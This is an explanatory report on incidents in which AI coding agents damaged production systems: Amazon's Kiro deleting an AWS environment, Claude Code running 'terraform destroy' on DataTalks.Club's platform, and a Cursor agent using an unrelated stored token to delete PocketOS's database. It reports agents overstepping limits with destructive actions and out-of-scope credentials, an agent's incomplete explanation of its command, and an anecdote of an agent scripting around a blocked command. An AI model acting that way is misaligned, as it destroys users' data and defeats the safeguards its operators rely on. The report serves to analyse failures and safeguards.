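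Amazon responded to the Financial Times on its corporate blog, calling the interruption brief and blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected". (In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) The spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user configures it otherwise. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

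Both accounts can be true, because the Financial Times' sources describe the action the agent chose, while Amazon describes why the agent was able to take it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

Amazon has also not explained what happened to the approval prompt. The engineer may have seen the deletion and approved it, as Alexey Grigorev did before he lost his database, or may have configured Kiro to act without asking, in which case nobody considered the deletion before it ran. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times that "the engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests the second explanation. The employee also called the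 outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon and its critics also disagree about how much the failure mattered. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption, and that the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions (groups of data centres). Quinn says Cost Explorer went down for the whole of AWS's mainland China operation, which AWS keeps separate from the rest of its cloud. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that the failure affected one of two regions there. Quinn and the spokesperson could both be right if AWS serves Cost Explorer to all of mainland China from a single region. Either way, the harm was small because customers' websites and databases kept running.

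The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident involving an AI tool, which Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* identifies as Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore disputed which division had the incident, but seems to accept that there was one. Nobody has described it in enough detail to judge what role the tool played.

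### Peer review for production access

Amazon says it introduced "numerous safeguards" after the Cost Explorer failure but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. This implies that an engineer could previously access at least some production systems without a colleague's approval. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare software company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

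The Stack points out that Amazon did not define a peer or specify whether the rule covers an agent's access as well as a person's. The rule's effect also depends on whether the peer approves access or each change. Suppose an engineer asks for access to repair Cost Explorer, a colleague agrees, and the engineer then starts an agent. The colleague never sees the command that deletes the environment. If the colleague had to approve each change, they would see the deletion before it ran, and would probably question it if they knew the system. Amazon's phrase, "production access", fits the weaker check, approving access, at least as well as it fits approving each change.

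Changing the role would be a more direct remedy, because a role without permission to delete the environment would prevent both people and agents from deleting it. Amazon presumably did correct the role, since it named the role as the cause, but it didn't mention this in its public statement. It also didn't say there whether it had looked for other roles with the same fault. In a company with thousands of engineers, finding those would be more valuable than fixing the one that had already caused an outage.

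### Two retail failures in four days

The failures in March 2026 affected Amazon's shopping site, a separate business from AWS. On 2 March the site showed customers wrong delivery times. Amazon lost about 120,000 orders as a result, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained. An internal review identified Q as a primary contributor.

On 5 March, Amazon's shopping site failed for six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). According to the documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, and the failure was caused by a change that someone released without going through the formal approval process. No public information links that change to AI.

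The failure on 5 March thus led to about 50 times as many lost orders as the one in which Q played a part. Some of those customers probably ordered later, so the figures may overstate lost sales, but this would hardly change the comparison. Amazon would still have had the larger outage if it had stopped using AI tools on 1 March.

Amazon reviewed the failures on 10 March at a weekly meeting of its retail technology staff. Roytburg (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind the site, had told staff that the site's availability had not been good recently. Attendance at the meeting was normally optional, but according to Tom's Hardware, Treadwell seems to have asked people to come.

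A document prepared for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025, many with a "high blast radius". It originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. The Financial Times saw two versions and reported that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting. CNBC, which also saw the documents, reported that Treadwell acknowledged in a note that the company had not yet fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI.

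In its second rebuttal, published on 11 March, Amazon said that none of the incidents discussed at the meeting had involved AI-written code and that only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Roytburg quoted the post a day after it appeared with "an agent" instead of "an AI tool", so Amazon may have changed the wording. Amazon does not date the incident, but it was probably the one on 2 March, the only one of the two in which the internal review is known to have named Q.

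The rebuttal does not contradict the deleted passage, because Amazon's post covers one week's outages, while the draft described a pattern going back more than five months. Even if only one incident that week involved AI, AI-assisted changes may have contributed to several earlier ones. The reason for the deletion is also unclear. Someone at Amazon may have removed the phrase because it was embarrassing, or because they checked the incidents and found that the evidence did not support it. Telling which would require a list of the incidents since the third quarter of 2025, with the cause of each, and Amazon has not released one.

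### Advice from an old wiki

Amazon's statement that no AI-written code was involved does not rule out bad advice from an AI tool, which can also do harm, as it nearly did to Jason Lemkin at SaaStr.

Many internal wiki pages were correct when written but are now out of date. An engineer who opens such a page can see its author and when it was last edited, and may remember that the system has changed since. An AI tool that searches the wiki and answers in its own words can leave out these details, so a five-year-old instruction may read like current advice. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the tool drew a conclusion the page did not state outright. If so, an engineer who checked the page might not have found the advice there.

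Amazon says in its post that it "addressed the issue and updated internal guidance", but doesn't explain what the guidance covers. Correcting the wiki page would remove one source of bad advice but leave every other old page in place, and engineers told to check the output of AI tools can forget to do so when they are busy. A company could do more by having the tool show the age of each page it relies on or by keeping abandoned pages out of its search, and Amazon may have done either.

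### Whether "user error" rules out "AI error"

In its February post, Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is correct as far as permissions go, since a person with that role could have deleted the Cost Explorer environment by hand.

But an engineer is less likely than Kiro to delete a live service in order to rebuild it. Most engineers know that customers depend on the service and would hesitate. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Kiro chose that option as the best one. A role's excessive permissions can go unnoticed for years if the people who use it never try anything drastic, then become dangerous once an agent starts using it. So Amazon can be right that the role was at fault, even if that fault led to an outage only because an agent was using the role.

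The deletion would have failed if the role had been narrower. Cost Explorer would have stayed up if an engineer had read the command and refused it, or if Kiro had proposed a repair that kept the service running. According to the available accounts, all three factors contributed to the outage. "User error" describes one or two of them and "AI error" describes another, so evidence for one label does not refute the other.

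The wiki incident had even more conditions. Somebody left a page out of date, the AI tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, and the engineer followed the advice. In its own defence, Amazon adds that its systems let the engineering team's mistake do more damage than it should have, which is an admission about the systems. An engineer will sometimes act on bad information from an AI tool, a colleague or an old document, and a well-protected system keeps the resulting damage small. The admission also makes Amazon's claim, in the same sentence, that the cause was "unrelated to AI" hard to accept. The company could fairly have written that the AI tool's advice was one cause and the lack of protection a more important one.

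"User error" also leaves unclear whether the user was the engineer who started Kiro or the person who gave the role too many permissions. Quinn accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect a product. He says he cannot recall AWS previously publishing a blog post to demand that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. By 11 March, Amazon had published two such posts in three weeks. Quinn helps companies reduce their AWS bills for a living and writes partly to entertain, so his account of Amazon's motives is opinion. He does not claim that AI tools are especially dangerous or that Amazon's outages were unusually frequent or severe.

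Saying that AI caused an outage at Amazon can also mislead, because readers may assume that a model wrote faulty code for the shopping site. Nobody has shown that this happened in the week of 2 March. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions about that week's outages, but does not specify which in its post.

How the outage is labelled matters commercially because Amazon wants customers to trust Kiro with their own systems, but it matters less for preventing another outage. A role with narrower permissions would protect Cost Explorer from both a careless person and an agent with poor judgement, and Amazon could introduce it without settling who was to blame.

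### The reported sign-off rule

The Financial Times reported that Treadwell had told staff that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes before release. This is the best-known response to the March outages, but newspapers may have described it inaccurately. Amazon said that reports of "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools" were false.

Business Insider's documents offer a way to reconcile the two accounts. They describe a policy that required extra approval for changes to Amazon's most important retail systems, whether or not an AI tool had helped to make them. Amazon could then truthfully deny having a rule specifically for engineers who use AI tools, even though the policy applied to many of them. The Financial Times may also have been describing a proposal that Amazon dropped or broadened before the meeting. On the evidence available, a general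 policy seems more likely than one aimed only at AI, but settling the question would require the text of Treadwell's instructions.

A general rule also makes more sense. A rule for AI-assisted changes only works if engineers declare that they used AI, and they have a reason not to if it means a longer wait. It is also unclear what should count as AI-assisted. The engineer who followed advice from the wiki may have written the change without any help, in which case a check for AI-written code would have found nothing. The rule would not have applied to the 5 March change either, unless AI had an undisclosed part in it.

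### Ninety days of extra checks

The policy Business Insider found was a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV's summary of the report, it applied to 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect Amazon's shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two people to review it before release. The plan also included audits of changes, and Amazon intended to build automated checks. In the note CNBC obtained, Treadwell described the general idea as "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the shopping site.

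Limiting the policy to 335 systems was sensible. Two reviews for every change at a company of Amazon's size would take an enormous amount of time, much of it spent on internal tools that could be down for an hour without customers noticing. The limit confines the delay to systems where a mistake stops people from buying things, because outages there do the most harm.

It is less clear whether the extra reviewers would have prevented the March failures. A second reviewer could have prevented the wrong delivery times only by knowing that the wiki was out of date or by noticing the effect of the change. Two reviewers who trust the same wiki can make the same mistake, and a person can read a faulty change without seeing the problem, as happened in the Sketch outage.

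On 5 March, by contrast, someone released a change without using Amazon's existing approval process. Requiring more approvals within that process does not stop changes that bypass it, and may give people in a hurry another reason to bypass it. The requirement to document changes does address the problem, because it tells engineers to use the process every time, but they can still ignore it unless the release software blocks changes that lack the necessary approvals. The public summaries do not make clear whether Amazon's software did this during the 90 days.

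The audits would let managers find changes that had skipped the process, but only after release, when it is too late to prevent an outage. People may still skip the process less often if they expect someone to notice. The audits could also show Amazon how often people skipped it. If that happened every week rather than once a year, it would suggest that the process was too slow for the work people had to do, rather than an individual lapse.

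The automated checks were potentially the most useful part of the policy. A program could block undocumented changes to Tier-1 systems, or release each change to a small share of shoppers and withdraw it if orders fell. Such checks could have limited the harm on both 2 and 5 March without anyone having to know about the wiki or remember the process. But Amazon still had to build them, so for much of the 90 days the policy probably depended on people following it.

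Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg. Quinn argues that mandatory peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. Roytburg describes the October group as mostly middle managers, so the cuts may have removed fewer reviewers than the totals suggest. Still, two reviews per change take more of engineers' time than one, and none of the reports mentions Amazon setting aside time for them. An Amazon engineer who spoke anonymously to Fortune described colleagues who rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, quotes only this one engineer, so the remark is not evidence of how most teams at Amazon work.

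If the 90 days began with the meeting on 10 March, they ended around 8 June. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it then made the two reviews permanent, replaced them with automated checks or let the policy lapse. It has released no figures for outages, skipped approvals or waiting times during the period. Without them, a summer with few outages on the shopping site would be weak evidence that the policy worked, because four serious incidents in one week is unusually many and the following months would probably have been better anyway.

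In October 2026 Amazon cut hundreds more jobs in its retail unit, which may have reduced the number of available reviewers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, lists retail engineering teams among those affected but does not link the cuts to the systems that the reset had covered.

### Pressure to use AI

Amazon was meanwhile pressing its engineers to use the tools, although by Treadwell's account their safeguards were not yet fully in place. It had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. An internal leaderboard called KiroRank scored employees by their activity on Kiro.

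A target like this can contribute to an outage because it counts use without regard to the task. An engineer who has hardly used Kiro all week has a reason to give it the next job, even if it is a repair to a live system that the engineer would normally do by hand. Deadlines can have a similar effect. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that some of his firm's clients (he did not mean AWS specifically) see developers under strain who "end up giving the AI a bit too much latitude". Such pressures could plausibly have contributed to the Cost Explorer failure, but no published account explains why the engineers used Kiro that day. They may simply have thought it was the quickest way to fix the problem.

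There is better evidence that the pressure changed how people worked. In May 2026, two months into the 90 days, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their counts of tokens, the small units of text that models process. The practice has become known as "tokenmaxxing". Roytburg (2026), in *That doesn’t sound very healthy*, relays an analyst's warning that it might turn AI use into a game. One employee told 404 Media about cheating on the leaderboard after managers complained that the employee used AI too little.

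The cheating shows that some employees felt obliged to use AI whether or not it was useful. Using tokens on pointless tasks doesn't damage a shopping site, but the same pressure might lead employees to give an agent a job that doesn't suit it. The cheating also made Amazon's figures for AI use less reliable, and the company would need accurate figures to find out whether teams that use more AI have more outages.

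Amazon shut down KiroRank on 29 May. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The company's announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons for the closure were cheating and cost. A spokesperson described the leaderboard as an informal project by a group of employees, but Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that users could earn badges for their internal company profiles.

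The Miami Herald also reports that Amazon moved from counting tokens to a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks AI-assisted code that ships. Employees can't raise this number by having an agent summarise the same document repeatedly. However, the new measure could make the outages worse. Tokenmaxxing mostly wasted money, but a team that wants a better score now has to release more AI-assisted changes to live systems. Unless Amazon also counts the failures that follow, the measure rewards releasing these changes, which the 90-day policy was meant to slow down.

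Researchers at DORA, a Google programme that studies how organisations deliver software, reached a similar view of leaderboards in general. They accept that leaderboards can encourage people to experiment but conclude that the harm largely outweighs the benefit, partly because conspicuous and expensive activity gets the credit while careful engineering goes unnoticed. For example, a usage score would not record that an engineer had prevented an outage.

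In October 2026 Amazon went further and revised the guidelines that define a software engineer's job. In the accompanying memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, senior engineers call token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures. They warn that targeting these numbers can raise costs and make software more complex, and they prefer to judge engineers by long-term results. In principle this should help with reliability, because a change that takes down the checkout is a bad result for the engineer, however much AI was involved.

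The memo still tells engineers who have not yet made AI part of their daily work to do so "as soon as possible", and warns that those who don't adapt risk being left behind. It also partly defends the flawed measures, saying they correlate well with the results that matter and will probably continue to for some time. A manager could read this as permission to keep watching the same numbers. Press coverage emphasised the other half of the message. *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated* (Kobie, 2026) counts Amazon among the companies telling engineers to stop using AI for its own sake.

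Amazon also continued to value speed. Besides the new guidelines, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team called Velocity Labs that took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Working this fast carries little risk for a new product with no customers, much as losing an app he had not launched did Lemkin little harm. It is riskier for the checkout, and Amazon has not explained publicly how its engineers should tell which systems still need the slower pace of the 90-day policy.

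## DataTalks.Club: infrastructure destroyed with Terraform

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community with free courses in subjects such as data engineering and machine learning. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev runs the platform on his own, so nobody else was watching when Claude Code deleted it. He had it running again about a day later.

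Nearly everything known about the incident comes from him. He published a postmortem in alexeyondata on 6 March and later gave an interview to Rootly, which sells incident management software. The interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, is undated. He is frank about his mistakes in both accounts, but neither includes a full log of the agent's session, and they differ on some details.

### Terraform and its state file

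HashiCorp's program Terraform builds cloud systems from configuration files. The command `terraform plan` shows which changes would make the real systems match those files, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything that Terraform manages in that project.

Terraform also needs a state file, which links each item in the configuration to a real object in the cloud, as HashiCorp's *State* explains. If the configuration specifies one database, the state file records which database on AWS that is. Without the file, Terraform cannot tell which resources already exist and which it still has to create, according to *What Is Terraform State?*, a guide from Pulumi, a competitor. Users often ask why Terraform doesn't just inspect the cloud on every run. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* says that doing without the file would only move a lot of complexity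 elsewhere.

By default, Terraform keeps this file on the computer where someone runs it, though HashiCorp recommends storing it online. The same command can therefore do very different things on two computers:

| What the state file lists | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tries to build everything again | Deletes nothing |
| Only the duplicates from that attempt | Builds whatever is still missing | Deletes the duplicates |
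| The real course platform | Adds only what is new | Deletes the course platform |

Grigorev's new laptop went through all three situations in about an hour.

### The evening of 26 February

He was setting up a new community, AI Shipping Labs, and moving its website to AWS. His cautious plan was to move the existing simple site first, then the domain name, then put a new version on a subdomain, and switch over only when everything worked.

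He already had a Terraform project for the course platform and decided to add the new site to it, so that both could share a private network and the machine he used to access it. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but he went ahead to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The decision was defensible for someone who knew the setup well and teaches Terraform in his courses, but it meant that a command for a small new website now also applied to the course platform.

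At about 10 p.m. he let the agent run `plan` and then `apply`. He recalls in the Rootly interview that the plan listed about a hundred new resources, when he expected five or six. He had switched off Claude Code's approval prompts, so the agent was already creating them by the time he noticed. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The state file was still on his old computer. He hadn't thought to copy it because he assumed it was in S3, Amazon's online file storage.

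He asked the agent to find and delete the duplicate resources using AWS's command-line tool. In the interview, he says he also told it to leave production alone and to show him a list first. This was a fairly safe way to clean up, since the agent had to identify each resource it deleted. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer and copied it to his new one. Believing the cleanup was finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the original ones. This was also reasonable, because the archive held the best record of what belonged to production.

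The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that the old state file had replaced the new one. The agent was still deleting duplicates one by one, and when it couldn't finish that way, it proposed `terraform destroy`, saying this "would be cleaner and simpler". He agreed because Terraform had created the duplicates and could presumably remove them. The quotation comes from his postmortem. In the interview he remembers the agent calling one-by-one deletion boring, but he wrote the postmortem about a week after the event, so its wording is probably more accurate.

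This would have been good advice a few minutes earlier, before the old state file was in place. Now the command deleted the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. If the old file had completely replaced the new one, as he describes, the command could not have removed the remaining duplicates. He discovered the deletion when the course website wouldn't load.

Fortune attributes the incident to a setup mistake on the new laptop that kept the automation from correctly identifying which systems were real. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because when the agent ran `destroy`, Terraform had an accurate record of production for the first time that evening. If Grigorev had left his old computer switched off, the same command would have removed only the duplicates.

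Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributes the loss to improper supervision. But Grigorev was supervising when the command came up. He saw it and let it run, and he would probably have approved it if Claude Code had asked. Approval prompts would have been more useful earlier, when he could have questioned the hundred resources before any existed, or seen that the agent was about to unpack the archive into the live folder.

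Before destroying anything, Terraform itself normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". The timeline in alexeyondata refers to an "auto-approve" command, so the agent apparently skipped this step. The list would have included the production database. Grigorev needed to know this, but the agent's explanation left it out.

### Backups that disappeared with the database

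Grigorev was calm at first because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. He opened the console for RDS, Amazon's managed database service, and found no backups. The event log showed that AWS had made one that morning, but when he clicked on it, nothing opened.

Deleting an RDS database through AWS's API also deletes its automated backups by default, but not manual snapshots, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, had a similar weakness in its backup design. Since 2018, AWS customers have been able to keep the automated backups (*Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*, 2018). They can also request a final snapshot when deleting the database. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly recommends taking one even if the customer keeps the automated backups, because those eventually expire. AWS support told Grigorev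 that the deletion request clearly specified deleting everything, so Terraform presumably sent it without either option.

He had not known that any of this could happen, and AWS's documentation could easily have misled him. AWS states on a help page about deleting databases that RDS keeps automated backups for the configured period after a deletion. That is true if the customer chooses to keep them, but someone who read only this sentence would expect the backups to be there.

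Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a paid AWS support plan that promised a reply within an hour when production was down. The plan adds about 10% to his AWS bill, which is more than he had hoped to save by sharing the network if the bill is above $100 a month. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot on AWS's side that he couldn't see. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers fairly quickly with Terraform and merged several load balancers into one.

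The snapshot appeared in his console 24 hours after the deletion, and he recreated the database from it. The table of students' answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. He writes that AWS restored everything, but a snapshot from 2 a.m. would not contain homework submitted in the 21 hours between then and the deletion. He doesn't say whether students had to resubmit anything or whether AWS's copy was more recent.

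Grigorev was lucky that a copy existed. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* warns that customers cannot recover automated backups they chose not to keep. It advises anyone who has deleted a database by mistake to contact support immediately because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days, so teams cannot rely on it. While he waited, Grigorev worked out how he might reconstruct the data engineering course then in progress, but he expected the records of older courses to be gone for good. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the data as lost, so anyone adding up damage from such entries would overstate the harm in this case.

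### Six safeguards

Grigorev started working on safeguards before he knew whether he would recover the data. The postmortem describes five main changes, and the interview adds a sixth.

| Change | Failure it answers | Where he reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Backups in S3, outside Terraform's control | The backups disappeared with the database | Both |
| Daily test restore | He had never fully tested restoring a backup | Postmortem |
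| Deletion protection in Terraform and in AWS | One command could delete the database | Both |
| State file in S3 | The new laptop had no record of the live systems | Postmortem |
| Grigorev reads every plan and runs the commands himself | The agent ran `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` for him | Postmortem |
| Separate Terraform project for the new site | Commands for the new site also covered the course platform | Interview |

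The S3 backups matter most because they protect against permanent data loss, the worst possible outcome that night. Every night a scheduled job exports the latest backup as a set of files that depend on neither the database nor Terraform. Grigorev also turned on versioning, so S3 keeps earlier versions of a file if someone deletes it. He points out that nobody can delete a bucket, the container that holds the files, without emptying it first. Running `terraform destroy` again would not delete these copies. But they are probably in the same AWS account as the database, and if so, an agent with his full permissions could still delete them, though it would need several deliberate commands.

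The daily restore test is unusually thorough for a one-person project. At about 3 a.m., an hour after the normal backup, a program builds a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program then runs a simple query, such as counting the rows in one table, to check that the database works. The system stops the new copy so that Grigorev pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. He always has a recent copy that he can start if production fails.

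With this test, he would have known whether he could restore a backup, but not that the backups would be deleted with the original database. The restored copy also helps with the second problem, because it is a separate database that AWS wouldn't delete along with production. However, one row count is a weak check, because a backup with half the homework missing could pass if the counted table was complete. The test also restores only the automated backup, not the S3 files, so he might not notice a fault in the S3 export until he needed it.

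Grigorev can protect the database from deletion in both Terraform and AWS. In Terraform, he can mark the database so that any plan to delete it fails, which stops a `destroy` command before it removes anything. The AWS setting makes RDS reject any request to delete the database, whichever program sends it, but Terraform might have deleted other parts of the platform by then. AWS turns this setting on by default for databases created in its web console, but Grigorev created his with Terraform, so he had to turn it on himself.

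Either protection would probably have saved the database on 26 February. Grigorev acknowledges that someone can still switch them off from the command line, and an agent might do so to get past the error that blocks a deletion. But that error would at least have shown him that the agent was trying to delete the production database, and he approved `destroy` only because he didn't know that.

Moving the state file to S3 fixes the first thing that went wrong. The new laptop would have loaded the correct file, the plan would have listed a handful of resources, and he would have had no duplicates to clean up and no archive to unpack. On its own, though, this change makes a careless `destroy` more dangerous, because the command can delete production resources from any computer that has his credentials, whereas on a laptop without a state file it has nothing to delete. Shared state therefore needs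 deletion protection too. It also helps that the new site now has its own project, so a `destroy` command for AI Shipping Labs can no longer delete the courses as well.

In the last change described in the postmortem, Grigorev disabled Claude Code's permissions to run commands automatically and to write files when he works with Terraform. He would generate a plan, read it and run the commands himself. If he had followed this procedure in February, he would have seen the hundred resources in time, and he believes he would not have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run `destroy`. But the procedure works only if he keeps following it, and he can restore the permissions at any time or skim a long plan when tired.

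### What he declined to do

In March, before anything launched, Grigorev was considering separate AWS accounts for the development and production versions of AI Shipping Labs. By the time of the Rootly interview, he had decided to keep everything in one account to avoid the extra work. The course platform's development and production systems also shared one state file, and he gives no sign of having split them. He says he would ideally separate them completely but doesn't want to pay too much.

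If he had a team for each service, he would use separate accounts, which would make an accident like this one "technically impossible". That is true if the agent has credentials only for the development account. If the same laptop also has the production credentials, an agent can use them, as the PocketOS agent did with a stray token.

He also turned down Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform from a shared server after someone approves the proposed change. He says that pushing a change to GitHub and then approving it himself would be overkill for one person. Atlantis would not give him a second opinion, but the production credentials could stay on the server, so the agent on his laptop would not need them.

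His choices seem reasonable for a free course platform with one maintainer. If the incident happens again and the S3 backups work, he should need a few hours to rebuild and lose at most a day of submissions. A company that takes payments or stores medical records could not accept that so easily. This reasoning depends heavily on the backups, so the fewer other safeguards he has, the more the restore test matters.

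Grigorev says he should have stronger isolation. He argues in the interview that blocking particular commands doesn't work against capable agents. He retells a story he saw on Twitter in which someone blocked `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders, and Codex wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but it fits the way agents retry after an error. His own incident was somewhat similar, because the agent used a broader command when it couldn't remove the duplicates one at a time. He concludes that an agent should have no route to the production database.

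A filter on `terraform destroy` might still have helped him, because the agent wasn't trying to delete production. It would have had to go back to deleting named resources or ask him what to do. Command filters are an easy way to protect against that sort of accident, but they are much weaker when an agent keeps looking for another way to do what the filter blocks.

### Which changes lasted

Grigorev had evidently kept the S3 backups and both kinds of deletion protection described in the postmortem, since they also appear in the interview. He had also begun using the backups to experiment with real data on his own computer, where a script turns the exported files back into a working database. Each time he does this, he also tests the S3 copy, which the daily restore test didn't cover.

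He doesn't mention the daily restore test itself, the move of the state file or the ban on agents running Terraform. He was answering a general question about guardrails, so these omissions don't mean he had dropped the measures. The state file is probably still in S3, since moving it back would take effort and gain nothing. He may have kept the restore test too, or decided that the export script was enough.

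It is harder to guess whether he has kept the ban. In March he wrote that agents would no longer execute Terraform commands and that the safeguards were "staying". In the interview he says that an agent shouldn't have access to the production database, but that he accepts the trade-off in his own case. This suggests that an agent on his laptop could still reach production. He might still forbid it to run Terraform, but he would then be relying on his own settings and habits rather than the kind of boundary he recommends. The ban is also the only one of the six changes that slows him down whenever he changes his infrastructure, and he says he doesn't want to go back to the old way of working because agents save him so much time.

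Grigorev continued to give work to coding agents. *Alexey On Data* lists his 3 April post about a team of agents, one of them in an on-call role, which he had tried on five projects. On 17 April he described building the AI Shipping Labs website with such teams, and on 22 May he described a system for shipping code from his phone by talking to Claude Code. The summaries of these posts don't mention Terraform. A Terraform plan with a hundred entries would be hard to read on a phone, but he may well do that part of the work at a desk.

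## PocketOS and Railway: a database deleted with a stored access token

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS keeps its data with Railway, its hosting company. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, eight weeks after a command destroyed Alexey Grigorev's platform. Grigorev had seen that command and let it run, but according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent that deleted the company's database acted entirely on its own initiative.

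Both companies have published accounts. Crane posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, when he was still without his data and had already contacted lawyers. He mostly blames Railway and Cursor, the company that makes the agent. Railway replied on its blog the following Tuesday with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the company's side. Much of the post promotes Railway's products for AI agents. The two accounts agree on the order of events and differ mainly over access tokens and backups.

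### A single request

The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means that a service doesn't accept a program's password or key. An engineer would normally correct the credential or ask whoever manages it, but the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database's files on Railway.

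The agent needed a token to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, the interface that lets programs control the platform. In nine seconds, Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups.

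Neither company explains why a staging task ended in the loss of a production volume. When Crane questioned the agent, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of why it acted, but Railway's design makes such a mistake easy. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its instances, one for each environment, and the deletion request specifies only the volume. If PocketOS's staging and production databases were two instances of one volume, a request meant to delete the staging database would have deleted both. The agent may also have picked the wrong volume. Railway could probably tell from its records which happened, but Abdelwahab doesn't say.

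### Three days without the data

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS resorted to its most recent usable backup, which was three months old.

The deletion happened on a Friday, and some of Crane's customers could not run their businesses without PocketOS. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from calendar entries, confirmation emails and records at the payment company Stripe. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them. He expected that mismatch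 alone to take weeks to clean up.

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) both report a 30-hour outage. The figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it is the time that had passed since the outage began. His customers were working again from the old backup when he wrote the post, but the missing three months of data came back only on the third day. PocketOS presumably then had to merge the recovered database with the bookings its customers had entered in the meantime, though Crane does not appear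 to have described that work.

### A safeguard that the API skipped

Crane complains that Railway deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation. Railway doesn't dispute this, but it already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard.

Before the incident, Abdelwahab had explained this soft delete in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. Railway first checks that the person is an administrator and asks for a second login step if they have set one up. It then schedules the deletion for two days later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise it erases the data from the disk. The article's sample code also has a branch that deletes a volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay. Railway didn't delay volume deletions requested through the API, so the agent's request took effect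 at once.

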